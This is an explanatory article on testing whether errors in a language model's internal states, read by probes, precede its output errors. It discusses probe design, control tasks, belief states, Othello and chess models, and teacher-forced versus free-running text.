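# Testing whether errors in a language model's internal state come before errors in its output

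## What it means for an internal error to come before an output error

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and estimates, at each point, which piece of text comes next. It makes an output error when it writes a wrong word or gives the right word a low probability. Researchers can also read part of what the model computes before it produces that output, and they find errors there too. For example, a model processing a story may represent an object's location incorrectly well before it writes anything about that object. Researchers use lead-lag analysis to test which kind of error comes first along a text, and by how many words or word-pieces. If internal errors reliably came first, they could serve as a warning and would give a clue to how output errors arise. However, "first" has two meanings here, only one of which concerns time.

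### Hidden states, outputs and probes

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, numbered from left to right. Each token passes through a stack of layers. After each layer, every position has a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden state of that position at that layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays out the computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers.

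Information moves up the grid because each layer adds its result to the vector it received. It also moves right through attention, which lets a position take in information from earlier positions, but it never moves left. If one cell is edited and the model is rerun, only cells in higher layers at the same or later positions can change. The hidden states at position 40 therefore depend only on tokens 1 to 40.

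At the top of each column the model turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For position $t$ and final layer $L$,

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{L,t})\big),$$

where $h_{L,t}$ is the hidden state, norm rescales it, $W$ is a fixed matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The correct-token probability is the share that $p_t$ gives to the right next token, or to all acceptable next tokens together. An output error is a position at which the model emits, or gives most probability to, a wrong token.

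A probe is a small, usually linear classifier. Researchers fit it to hidden states for which they know the true answer, such as which object is in a box, and then test it on other hidden states. An internal error occurs where the probe's reading disagrees with the true state. The onset of an error is the position where it begins, and the lead is the number of positions by which the internal onset comes before the output onset.

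### At a single position the gap is one of depth

The final-layer hidden state at position $t$ determines the output at $t$ through the formula above, so an error in that state cannot precede the resulting output error at $t$ by even one token. A probe on a middle layer at the same position reads an earlier stage of the computation, but it still gives no lead in tokens because that stage is earlier only in depth.

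A probe can often recover the right answer from a model's internal state even when the model's output at the same token favors the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 80 causal yes/no questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time. The models' yes/no probabilities at that token favored the same answer 35% to 52.5% of the time.

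Two readouts of the same vector can give different answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had output the wrong value, a probe on the final layer still found the right one with an accuracy of 0.739. The significance of such gaps is disputed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the gap in its own tests to the output side, where the model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones but the cut-off between them is in the wrong place. Either way, these comparisons are within a column, so they cannot show that anything came first in the text.

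An internal error comes before an output error in time only if it occurs in the hidden state at an earlier token. Inside the model, that hidden state can affect the later output only through attention. When the model writes its own text, the hidden state can also affect later output through the words the model has already written.

### A key, a ring and box C

In a story about three boxes, box A starts with a pen, box B with a coin and box C with a key. Some sentences later, the owner replaces the key with a ring, and the word that completes this change is token 40. Box C holds the ring from then on, but a probe for the contents of box C still reads "key", so the internal onset is at token 40.

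The next part of the story is about the weather and the other boxes. An inventory follows, listing each box's letter and then immediately the object inside. Token 75 is the letter C, the first mention of box C since the change. The correct next token is "ring", but the model gives most of its probability to "key". The output onset is therefore at position 75, and the lead is 35 tokens.

Moving the inventory changes the lead. If the letter C falls at token 50, the lead is 10, and if it falls at token 140, the lead is 100. If the story ends without returning to box C, there is no output error. The first 40 tokens are the same in every version, and so are the hidden states up to position 40, because information never moves to earlier positions. The model therefore makes the same mistake at the same place each time, and the 35-token lead depends on when the story returns to box C. An average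 lead over many stories partly measures how long their writers wait before returning to a subject. A high correct-token probability between tokens 41 and 74 is also little evidence about the model's record of box C, because none of those tokens depends on it.

The example also assumes that the model keeps a record of box C at every position, which real models may not do. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this with seven boxes and sentences that put, remove and move objects. They fitted probes to the internal state of CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained on code, at the last token before the answer, to read which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3, against a chance level of about 0.12. Probes for the contents of the one box being asked about reached almost 0.9. The model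 seems to work out a box's contents when it needs them, using information it stored earlier at the tokens of each operation. In such a model, "the record of box C goes wrong at token 40" has to mean that the tokens around position 40 hold wrong information, or lack the information they should hold, and that the model later uses those tokens at position 75.

An old value that is still readable from the model's internal state is not in itself an error. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that when a user changes a request during a dialogue, the earlier and updated values can both stay readable. Whether there is an error depends on which value the model treats as current, and probes can get this wrong. When a readout at the point of decision got the current value wrong, three of the larger models still chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time.

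### Three ways to get a lead

As in the box story, a wrong state can sit at an early position until later text needs it and attention retrieves it. Tang and colleagues found a clear case, in which the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0" while the hat is in box 3. The instruction should change nothing, but the models mark the hat as removed from every box. This causes no visible error until the text turns to box 3, where CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84% of cases and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark at the word "hat" in the earlier sentence, at the best single layer, restored the hat in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively.

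The fetching also happens at a particular depth. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the country's token in a prompt asking for the capital of Russia with the one from a prompt about Japan. Replacing it at layers up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow because the information about the country had already been passed to later tokens.

An early hidden state can carry information about words the model will produce later. The hidden state at position 40 may hold no record of any box and still encode "key" as a word the model is likely to produce. Zahedi and colleagues had a chat model answer questions with step-by-step reasoning. For 89% to 92% of simple retrieval questions, the right answer was already the top word in the model's hidden states before any reasoning appeared. A probe for box contents can pick up such a word. The probe's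 error then does come before the output error, but this shows that the later output was predictable early, not that a broken record caused it.

An internal error and an output error may share a cause without one causing the other. For example, a story with many objects and many moves makes both more likely. The internal error can still appear first, because the probe gives a reading at every position while the text tests the output at only a few, so the probe has many more chances to fail early. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, measured the effect of complexity in readable short stories with up to four objects and four locations. Between the simplest and the hardest stories, accuracy in the OLMo 2 family of open models fell by 18 points at 1 billion parameters and by 7 points at 13 billion. Two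 models of about 70 billion parameters stayed near maximum accuracy throughout. Difficulty is therefore a serious rival explanation for small models, while large models make too few errors on such stories for the question to arise. Regression tests of whether internal errors come first have the same problem, since a common cause can drive both series.

One useful check is to compare positions within the same text, which holds overall difficulty constant. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) does this with Sudoku and a model that fills in cells in any order. Its probe ranks wrong cells above correct cells in the same puzzle, so puzzle difficulty alone cannot explain the ranking, though differences in difficulty between cells still could.

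### Same next symbol, different future

The usual explanation for why a model trained only to predict the next token would keep track of the contents of box C through 34 tokens that can be predicted without them comes from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use one that is small enough to work through by hand. It repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Its hidden states are S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit the random bit).

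An observer who sees the symbols but joins at an unknown point can only hold a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for emitting symbol $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

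where the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. Starting from one third on each state, two short histories give this:

| Symbols seen | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The two beliefs predict the next symbol equally well, but their predictions differ one symbol later. Suppose a model has seen 0, 1 but holds the belief that belongs to 1, 0. Its output at that position is still correct. If the random bit that comes next is 0, the model's updated belief predicts 1 with certainty, and if the bit is 1, the model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 1. The right symbol is 0 in both cases. The internal error therefore comes one position before the output error. As in the box story, the process that produced the text determines the length of this lead.

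A model that dropped the distinction would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less well, so training on next-token prediction rewards keeping it. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the usual architecture of language models) on harder processes and recovered the belief states from the hidden states by linear regression. One of these processes has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. For that process, distances between the model's internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The regression worked only when Shai and colleagues pooled all layers. In the final layer, which only has to predict the next token, the distinctions between belief states that share a prediction had largely disappeared.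 A probe that reads only the last layer may therefore miss stored errors.

### Belief states in large language models

Those transformers had trained on nothing else. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether ordinary language models do the same with a process they first see in the prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and fitted linear probes late in each sequence. At the best layer, the probes recovered the belief state with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes fitted to shuffled beliefs recovered almost nothing. For two of the four families of processes, the hidden states contained more information about the belief than next-token probabilities could account for. In a third family, this depended on the settings. In the fourth, beliefs and next-token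 probabilities carry the same information, so no linear probe could tell them apart.

The beliefs also affect the models' predictions. When Balcells and colleagues overwrote the beliefs at the last ten positions with those of another history, the predictions changed to match that history. Overwriting them with random beliefs did not have this effect. The experiments do not settle whether the surplus, the part of a belief that makes no difference to the next token, affects any later prediction, as it would have to for a stored error to show up in later output.

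*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. Dai, Gao and colleagues also found readable beliefs, but in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, replacing the entire hidden state did not change the predictions, however well the probe read it. They conclude that language models approximate these processes from a limited window of recent symbols and do not carry a full belief forward. This fits fairly well with what Balcells and colleagues measured. For most of their processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an optimal predictor that sees only the last three to five symbols. If the window is that short, a wrong state would disappear within a few tokens, and a stored error could not produce a lead of 35 tokens. Stories may be different, since attention can locate a named box.

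There is less evidence from natural text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features whose geometry resembles that of belief states. Of the 13 candidate groups found, 5 passed a test of whether the whole group predicts upcoming tokens better than its best single member. Levinson calls the result preliminary.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, built a known hidden variable into the text. He had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he steered its internal state at each token along one of eight directions, then trained a small transformer on the result. A probe on that transformer identified the active direction correctly at 57.7% of tokens. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process was correct at only 76.2%. Even the best possible reading of the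 text is therefore wrong at nearly a quarter of tokens, so if every disagreement with the true state counts as an internal error, the count will include mistakes that no model could have avoided.

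## Measuring internal error and output error at each position

Lead-lag analysis compares how wrong the internal state is at each position with how wrong the output is. Researchers have to construct both series, and their choices can shift the measured onset of an error by many tokens or add errors that the model never made.

### From hidden states to an internal-error series

Measuring both errors starts with a state variable that has one true value at every position, such as the contents of box C. Its labels must come from the world the text describes, not from the model. In board games, a program that applies the rules can compute the labels because the moves fully determine the board, but labelling still requires care. An Othello player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game record does not mark this, so Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, replayed every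 game to find out whose turn it was. In the chess notation that Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, a move takes two or three tokens and the board changes only when the move is complete, so they read the board only at each move's last token.

The probe has to be trained and tested on different sequences. Hidden states from one text resemble each other, so a probe trained on token 40 of a story can do well on token 41 by detecting which story it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoid this by dividing their questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. Their probe takes a hidden state from the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and predicts whether copying that state into a run that must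 answer at once makes that run answer correctly.

At each position $t$ the probe gives a probability $q_t(v)$ to every possible value $v$ of the state. If $v_t$ is the true value, the internal error and the margin are

$$e_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v q_t(v) \neq v_t\big], \qquad m_t = \log q_t(v_t) - \max_{v \neq v_t} \log q_t(v).$$

The margin is negative exactly when there is an error, but it also shows a record weakening before the error appears. If box C can hold only a ring or a key, and the probability of the correct answer, "ring", falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.4 over three tokens, the margin falls from 2.2 to 0.4 to −0.4. The error series stays at 0 for the first two tokens and changes to 1 at the third.

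Margins are comparable across positions only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, the probe is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. Training often disrupts calibration. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on equal numbers of successful and failed states, although on average only 17% of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were successful. An output of 0.5 from such a probe corresponds to a real chance of success of about 17%. This does not affect their results, which use a ranking score, but a rule that declares an error whenever the output is below 0.5 would make many mistakes. The usual fix is to refit the scale of the probe's scores on another set of sequences with the natural mix of successes and failures.

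Probe accuracy can also change with position in the sequence. Balogh and Jelasity fitted linear probes for the contents of all 64 squares in small chess models. As a game goes on, most of these probes get worse at identifying pieces, but their overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty, and empty squares are easy to classify. For a model trained on 10 million random games, accuracy averaged 95.5% over all squares but 88.1% over squares that held a piece or that the probe classified as holding one. If internal error were measured only on this second group of squares, it would appear to increase late in the game even where the model plays without a mistake. One remedy is to compare each margin with the mean and standard deviation of margins at the same position in error-free sequences.

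### Control tasks

A flexible probe can memorize labels, and its errors then reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing grammar probes by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the language explains these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

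*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memorizer, so the task may be trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the same probes had substantially lower control accuracy on an untrained network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's capacity.

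Position is the most important shortcut to rule out in lead-lag work. In the data of Mehrafarin and Konstas, states from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the text is. They built two controls to test for this. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between a label and its state. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. Position therefore explains a little of the score, and most of it comes from differences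 between states at the same position.

### A probe error depends on the target

Probes can read conflicting answers from the same hidden state. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, add three-digit numbers. They read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer, training some probes to find the first digit of the model's own answer and others to find the first digit of the true sum. The model was wrong on half of the 800 problems. In the last layers, the better probes found the model's digit about 92% of the time and the true digit more than 90% of the time. Even if the true-digit probes made no mistakes when the model was right, they must have found the true digit at least 80% of the time when the model was about to write a wrong one.

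A researcher who reads the true sum from these states would record few internal errors, while one who reads the model's answer from them and compares it with the true sum would record an error in nearly every failed problem. Neither reading shows how many tokens, if any, the model produces between an internal error and the output error. Detectors that compared the two readings, or that learned directly whether the answer was right, were more than 90% accurate, against 50% for guessing. On written step-by-step solutions to word problems, they were 80% to 90% accurate.

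Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the true sum became readable only much deeper in the network. A probe that could add should have found the sum at layer 5, so this is reasonable evidence that the probes were not adding. It is not conclusive, since deeper layers may put the inputs into a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues prefer a weaker interpretation, in which the states hold partial, noisy information about the right sum and the probe refines it.

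Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to other operations in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. When the model's answer was wrong, a probe on at least one layer gave the right result for 56.8% of subtractions, 26.3% of multiplications and 94.4% of divisions. With a probe on each layer, there were many chances to get a right result. Conversely, in 26.1% of the multiplications that the model got right, no layer's probe gave the right result. A lead-lag analysis would count each of these as an internal error that never reached the output.

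When the text leaves the state uncertain, as in Jerpelea's steered text, a fair error series would count only errors beyond those an ideal observer would make.

### Measures of output error

On the output side, let $p_t$ be the model's next-token probabilities at position $t$, $x_{t+1}$ the next token of a correct text, and $A_t$ the set of all acceptable next tokens. Three common measures are the surprisal of the correct token, the total probability on acceptable tokens, and top-choice error:

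$$s_t = -\log p_t(x_{t+1}), \qquad P_t = \sum_{x \in A_t} p_t(x), \qquad o_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_x p_t(x) \notin A_t\big].$$

Computing surprisal requires no labels beyond the text, but surprisal is also high when several continuations are right. For example, if an Othello model has learned random legal play perfectly and there are ten legal moves, it gives each a probability of 0.1. Its surprisal is then 2.3 nats, even though the model has made no error. $P_t$, the total probability on the legal moves, is correctly 1. However, computing $P_t$ requires a list of every acceptable token, which is available from the rules in chess or Othello but not for ordinary prose.

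Top-choice error is easy to interpret but coarse. Suppose a model gives ten legal moves a probability of 0.07 each and five illegal moves 0.06 each. Its top choice is legal, but if it samples its moves from these probabilities, it will play an illegal one 30% of the time. This model would also pass the stricter rule described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which requires the model's $K$ highest-scoring moves to all be legal when there are $K$ legal moves.

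### Asking on a side branch

None of these three measures can register a wrong record of box C until the text returns to box C. The remedy is to ask at every position. After token $t$, the researcher appends a fixed question $r$, such as "Box C contains the", scores each possible answer, throws the addition away and continues with token $t+1$ of the original text. The question leaves no trace, because later parts of the main text never see it. The score of an answer $a_v$, which may be several tokens long, is the sum of its log-probabilities:

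$$S_t(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{|a_v|} \log p\big(a_{v,j} \mid x_{1:t},\, r,\, a_{v,<j}\big).$$

There is a side-branch error at $t$ if the highest-scoring answer is not the true value $v_t$.

In the box story, the probe reads "key" from token 40, and the visible error comes at token 75. If the side branch after token 40 already gives "key", the 35-token lead disappears, because it came entirely from waiting for the story to mention box C again. If the side-branch answers first turn wrong at token 60, a 20-token lead remains that the layout of the story cannot explain. The method also gives the output as many chances to fail as the probe has.

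In an early version of this test, described in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used a chess notation in which each move begins with the square of the moving piece. They could then ask the model where a piece can go by adding its square to the game record. They asked about pieces that moved next in the actual game and about pieces that didn't. Some kinds of error were much more common for the pieces that didn't, partly, they suggest, because such prompts differ from the games the model learned from. In one case, the only legal answer was to move the queen to a square where it could be captured. An unusual question can therefore cause errors even when the model's record of the board is correct.

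Wrong answers may also come from a bias toward one reply. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, logic puzzles with the possible answers true, false and unknown, and scored the answers with the sum above at the end of each prompt. On puzzles with new wording, "unknown" scored highest in 999 of 1,000 cases, so accuracy was one third, no better than guessing. A linear probe at the same position was right 83.0% of the time, while probes fitted to random labels stayed near chance. They then added a fixed offset to each answer's score, chosen without correct labels so that the three answers came up equally often, and accuracy rose to 60.2%. Side-branch answers therefore need calibration as much as probes do. Without it, a biased model would appear to hold the wrong state at nearly every position where its favored answer is wrong.

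Mehrafarin and Konstas also test every position. They copy each hidden state from the written reasoning into the last token of a prompt that demands an immediate answer, and record whether the answer is right. This carries over a single vector, whereas a side branch keeps the whole context, so a failed copy may mean only that the information is at earlier tokens, where the model could still have reached it through attention. A probe on one hidden state has the same weakness. Tang and colleagues found models that work out a box's contents only when asked, and for these a side-branch answer can be right where the probe fails.

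### Othello, where the true board is known

Researchers can compute both series exactly in Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. The model received only lists of moves, not board positions.

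Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes did far better. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes with every turn. Linear probes trained with labels of that kind work almost perfectly.

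| Probe | Labels | Error on Othello-GPT | Error on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4% at the best layer | about 27% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7% at the best layer | about 26% |
| Linear (Cao and colleagues) | mine, theirs, empty | 0.6% at layer 5 | not given |

The 20% error comes mostly from the labeling scheme, and a lead-lag analysis that used this scheme would find internal errors everywhere. Li and colleagues also split hidden states randomly between training and testing, so states from the same game could appear in both sets. Cao and colleagues kept each game within one set and still got 0.6% error, so leakage does not explain the good results. Editing the board reading changes the moves that the network predicts, so the reading is not merely a by-product.

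Even an error rate of 0.6% per square gives about 0.4 wrong squares per position on a 64-square board. If the errors were independent, about a third of positions would contain at least one. Almost every game would then have an internal error within its first few moves, and any later illegal move would seem to have an internal precursor, even if the two were unrelated. The internal error series therefore has to include only the squares that determine whether the move is legal.

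Output errors are much rarer. On games it had not seen, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for a version trained on a far smaller set of championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Sampling moves from the network's probabilities gives a higher rate. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games this way with a network of the same design, 11.5% contained an illegal move, or about 0.2% per move.

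They also plot the probability of at least one illegal move up to each move number, calculated from the network's probabilities and averaged over games still free of illegal moves. This cumulative probability rises through the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. It would rise even if every move carried the same small risk, so the curve does not show that late moves are more likely to be illegal than early ones.

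A correct board reading does not guarantee a legal move. Balogh and Jelasity tested their chess models against an opponent that chose, from its legal moves, those that would make the board probe as wrong as possible. The models often responded with illegal moves. But for the models trained on the largest sets of games, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read, so in at least four out of five cases a misread board does not explain the error.

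### The step-length detector looks ahead

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels for illegal moves. It measures how far the hidden state travels from one move to the next, $d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$, where $z_t$ is the layer-5 hidden state at move $t$. It then compares this step with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the same move number in legal games, so that $g_t = -(d_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$ is high when the step is unusually short. The final score sets the average over four moves, beginning with the one under test, against the average over the four moves before it:

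$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} g_{t+i} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_{t-i}\right).$$

To test the score, they replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one and kept all the other moves. The score separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68. This rose to about 0.75 when they computed the steps from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into simpler components. A probe trained on labeled examples reached 0.94.

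The score at move $t$ uses hidden states up to move $t+3$, so it can rise before an illegal move occurs. Suppose the illegal move is number 20, the step there is two standard deviations shorter than usual, and all other steps are average. The score is then 0.71 at each of moves 17 to 20, above the threshold of 0.618 that Cao and colleagues chose. The altered and original games have the same moves and hidden states through move 19, so the apparent three-move warning comes entirely from move 20.

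This is not a problem for the detector's purpose, which is to locate illegal moves in a finished game. Testing whether internal errors come first would need a score that uses only steps up to move $t$, and any smoothing of a probe's margin would need the same limit. Even that would not be enough with these data, because the researchers inserted the illegal move themselves. The hidden state at move 20 therefore shows how the network responds to an illegal move in its input, not what preceded an error of its own.

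## Supplied text versus the model's own text

Lead-lag analysis concerns what comes before a model's own mistakes, so it matters whether researchers measure the two error series on text the model wrote or on text supplied to it.

### Three ways to run a model

In a teacher-forced run, the researcher supplies a correct reference text, and the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as a single forward pass over a question joined to its reference answer. If the model gives most probability to "key" where the text has "ring", it still predicts the next token with "ring" in the context. In a free-running run, the model writes the text itself, so "key" stays in the context.

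Researchers also often feed a finished free-running text back into the same model, usually to collect hidden states that the original run did not save. Because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, this second pass reproduces the states the model had while writing. As in teacher forcing, the text is fixed in advance, but it contains the model's own mistakes. A lead-lag test can therefore treat these states as if they had been saved during the original run.

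The recording is accurate only if the prompt, tokens and numerical precision are the same as in the original run. Text stored as plain characters may split into different tokens on the second pass. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) accidentally fitted probes at one precision and ran them at another, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Agreement up to the first output error

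Suppose that a text has only one correct continuation and that the model uses greedy decoding, which means it always writes its most probable token. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the reference text, and let $\tau$ be the first position at which the teacher-forced model's top choice is wrong:

$$\tau = \min\{t : \arg\max_x p(x \mid x_{1:t}) \neq x_{t+1}\}.$$

Both runs start from the same prompt. If the free-running text matches the reference through some token $t$ before $\tau$, the model has the same input in both runs and therefore the same top choice. That choice is the reference token $x_{t+1}$, so the model writes it and the texts match through token $t+1$. By induction, the texts match through token $\tau$, so all hidden states and output probabilities through position $\tau$ match too. The free-running model then writes a wrong token, and the runs differ from position $\tau+1$ on.

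In the box story, $\tau$ is 75, and the 35-token lead is the same in both runs. Their inputs first differ at token 76, where one run receives "ring" and the other "key". So one teacher-forced pass is enough to measure the lead to the first error in this simple case.

Failure on long free-running texts does not by itself show that errors cause more errors. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark for memorizing sequences of symbols, writes the probability of reproducing $k$ symbols without a mistake as

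$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\epsilon_j),$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the probability of an error at step $j$ when all earlier steps were correct. If every $\epsilon_j$ is 1%, the model gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Its teacher-forced accuracy is 99%, and no error has influenced any other.

### Sampling and more than one right continuation

When several tokens are acceptable, the two runs can separate without any error, because the model may produce a good token that is not the one in the reference. With sampling, this happens quickly. An Othello model that gives each of ten legal moves a probability of 0.1 has a one in 1,000 chance of matching three reference moves in a row. After the first mismatch, the two games have different boards. The labels therefore have to come from the text the model wrote, because comparing the hidden states of the sampled game with the boards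 of the reference game would record internal errors that the model never made.

With sampling, the output error can also come first. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 positions, it has a 63% chance of writing at least one wrong token, even though its top choice is always right. The wrong token may then cause the probe's error. Such sampling errors are probably common in Othello. The illegal-move rates of the two Othello networks were 0.01% for top choices and about 0.2% for sampled moves. If both rates hold for a single network, at least 19 in 20 of its sampled illegal moves came at positions where the top choice was legal.

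Researchers can avoid counting a sampling slip as a failure of prediction by defining the start of an output error from the model's probabilities rather than from the sampled token. They still have to stop the analysis at the slip, because everything after it has a wrong token in its context.

### What changes after a wrong token

Once the model has written "key" at token 76, a probe that reads "key" at later positions may only be detecting that word in the text. The true state is also no longer clear, because Box C holds the ring in the original story but the key in the model's text. The probe's reading is therefore an error if the labels come from the original story, but correct if they come from the model's text. In a game, an illegal move may leave no valid board.

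One solution is to judge each update against the model's own previous answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this in a task where models keep a running total. If a model wrongly reports 50 and then correctly adds 7 to get 57, the second step counts as correct.

Teacher forcing avoids these problems, but it removes any effect that an error would have had on later text, and it can also correct the model's internal state. For example, the word "ring" at token 76 of the reference text reveals what box C contains, so an internal error that would have lasted may end there.

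Zhang (2026), in *CTE-Bench*, measured how much a correct text gives away. Each test gives a model the code of a small program, such as a bank ledger, with some earlier requests and responses and one change to the code or stored data. The model then predicts the program's responses to 40 further requests. Zhang scored four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, on the responses that the change affected:

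| Earlier responses shown to the model | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| the correct ones | 54% to 62% |
| the model's own predictions | 25% to 33% |
| none of them | 23% to 29% |

Much of the fall between the top two rows probably comes from losing the information in the correct responses, rather than from errors causing more errors, because the models did no better when they saw none of their own predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts in the bottom row include all the requests from before the change, while the others include only the latest 20. In the free-running tests, the first wrong response typically came at the second or third request, so nearly all of the free-running score describes behavior after an error.

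Supplying part of the text can also show which error came first. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model that simulates a program by writing each command and then the resulting state. When the model wrote everything itself, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. Most failures therefore began with an error in the output. The model wrote a wrong command, and the state went wrong because the model applied that command.

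### Probes on text from another model

If a probe mainly reacts to wrong words in the text, it should also work on text that its model did not write. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes that flag invented names, dates and citations. They had five models write long factual answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each entity as supported or not. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and on Wikipedia passages with known errors, the labeling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

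On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe separated invented from supported entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with about 0.71 for measures of the model's uncertainty. A version that also trained adapters, small weights added to the model's layers, reached 0.90 and caught 72% of invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. The adapters change the hidden states, so this version no longer reads those of the original model. The linear probe would therefore be better for a lead-lag study.

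Obeso and colleagues then ran each model's adapter probe on text from the other four models. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. The reading model did not produce those errors, so most of the signal is available to a model that only reads the text. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, as expected if the reading model compares claims with facts it has learned, though their adapters were also larger.

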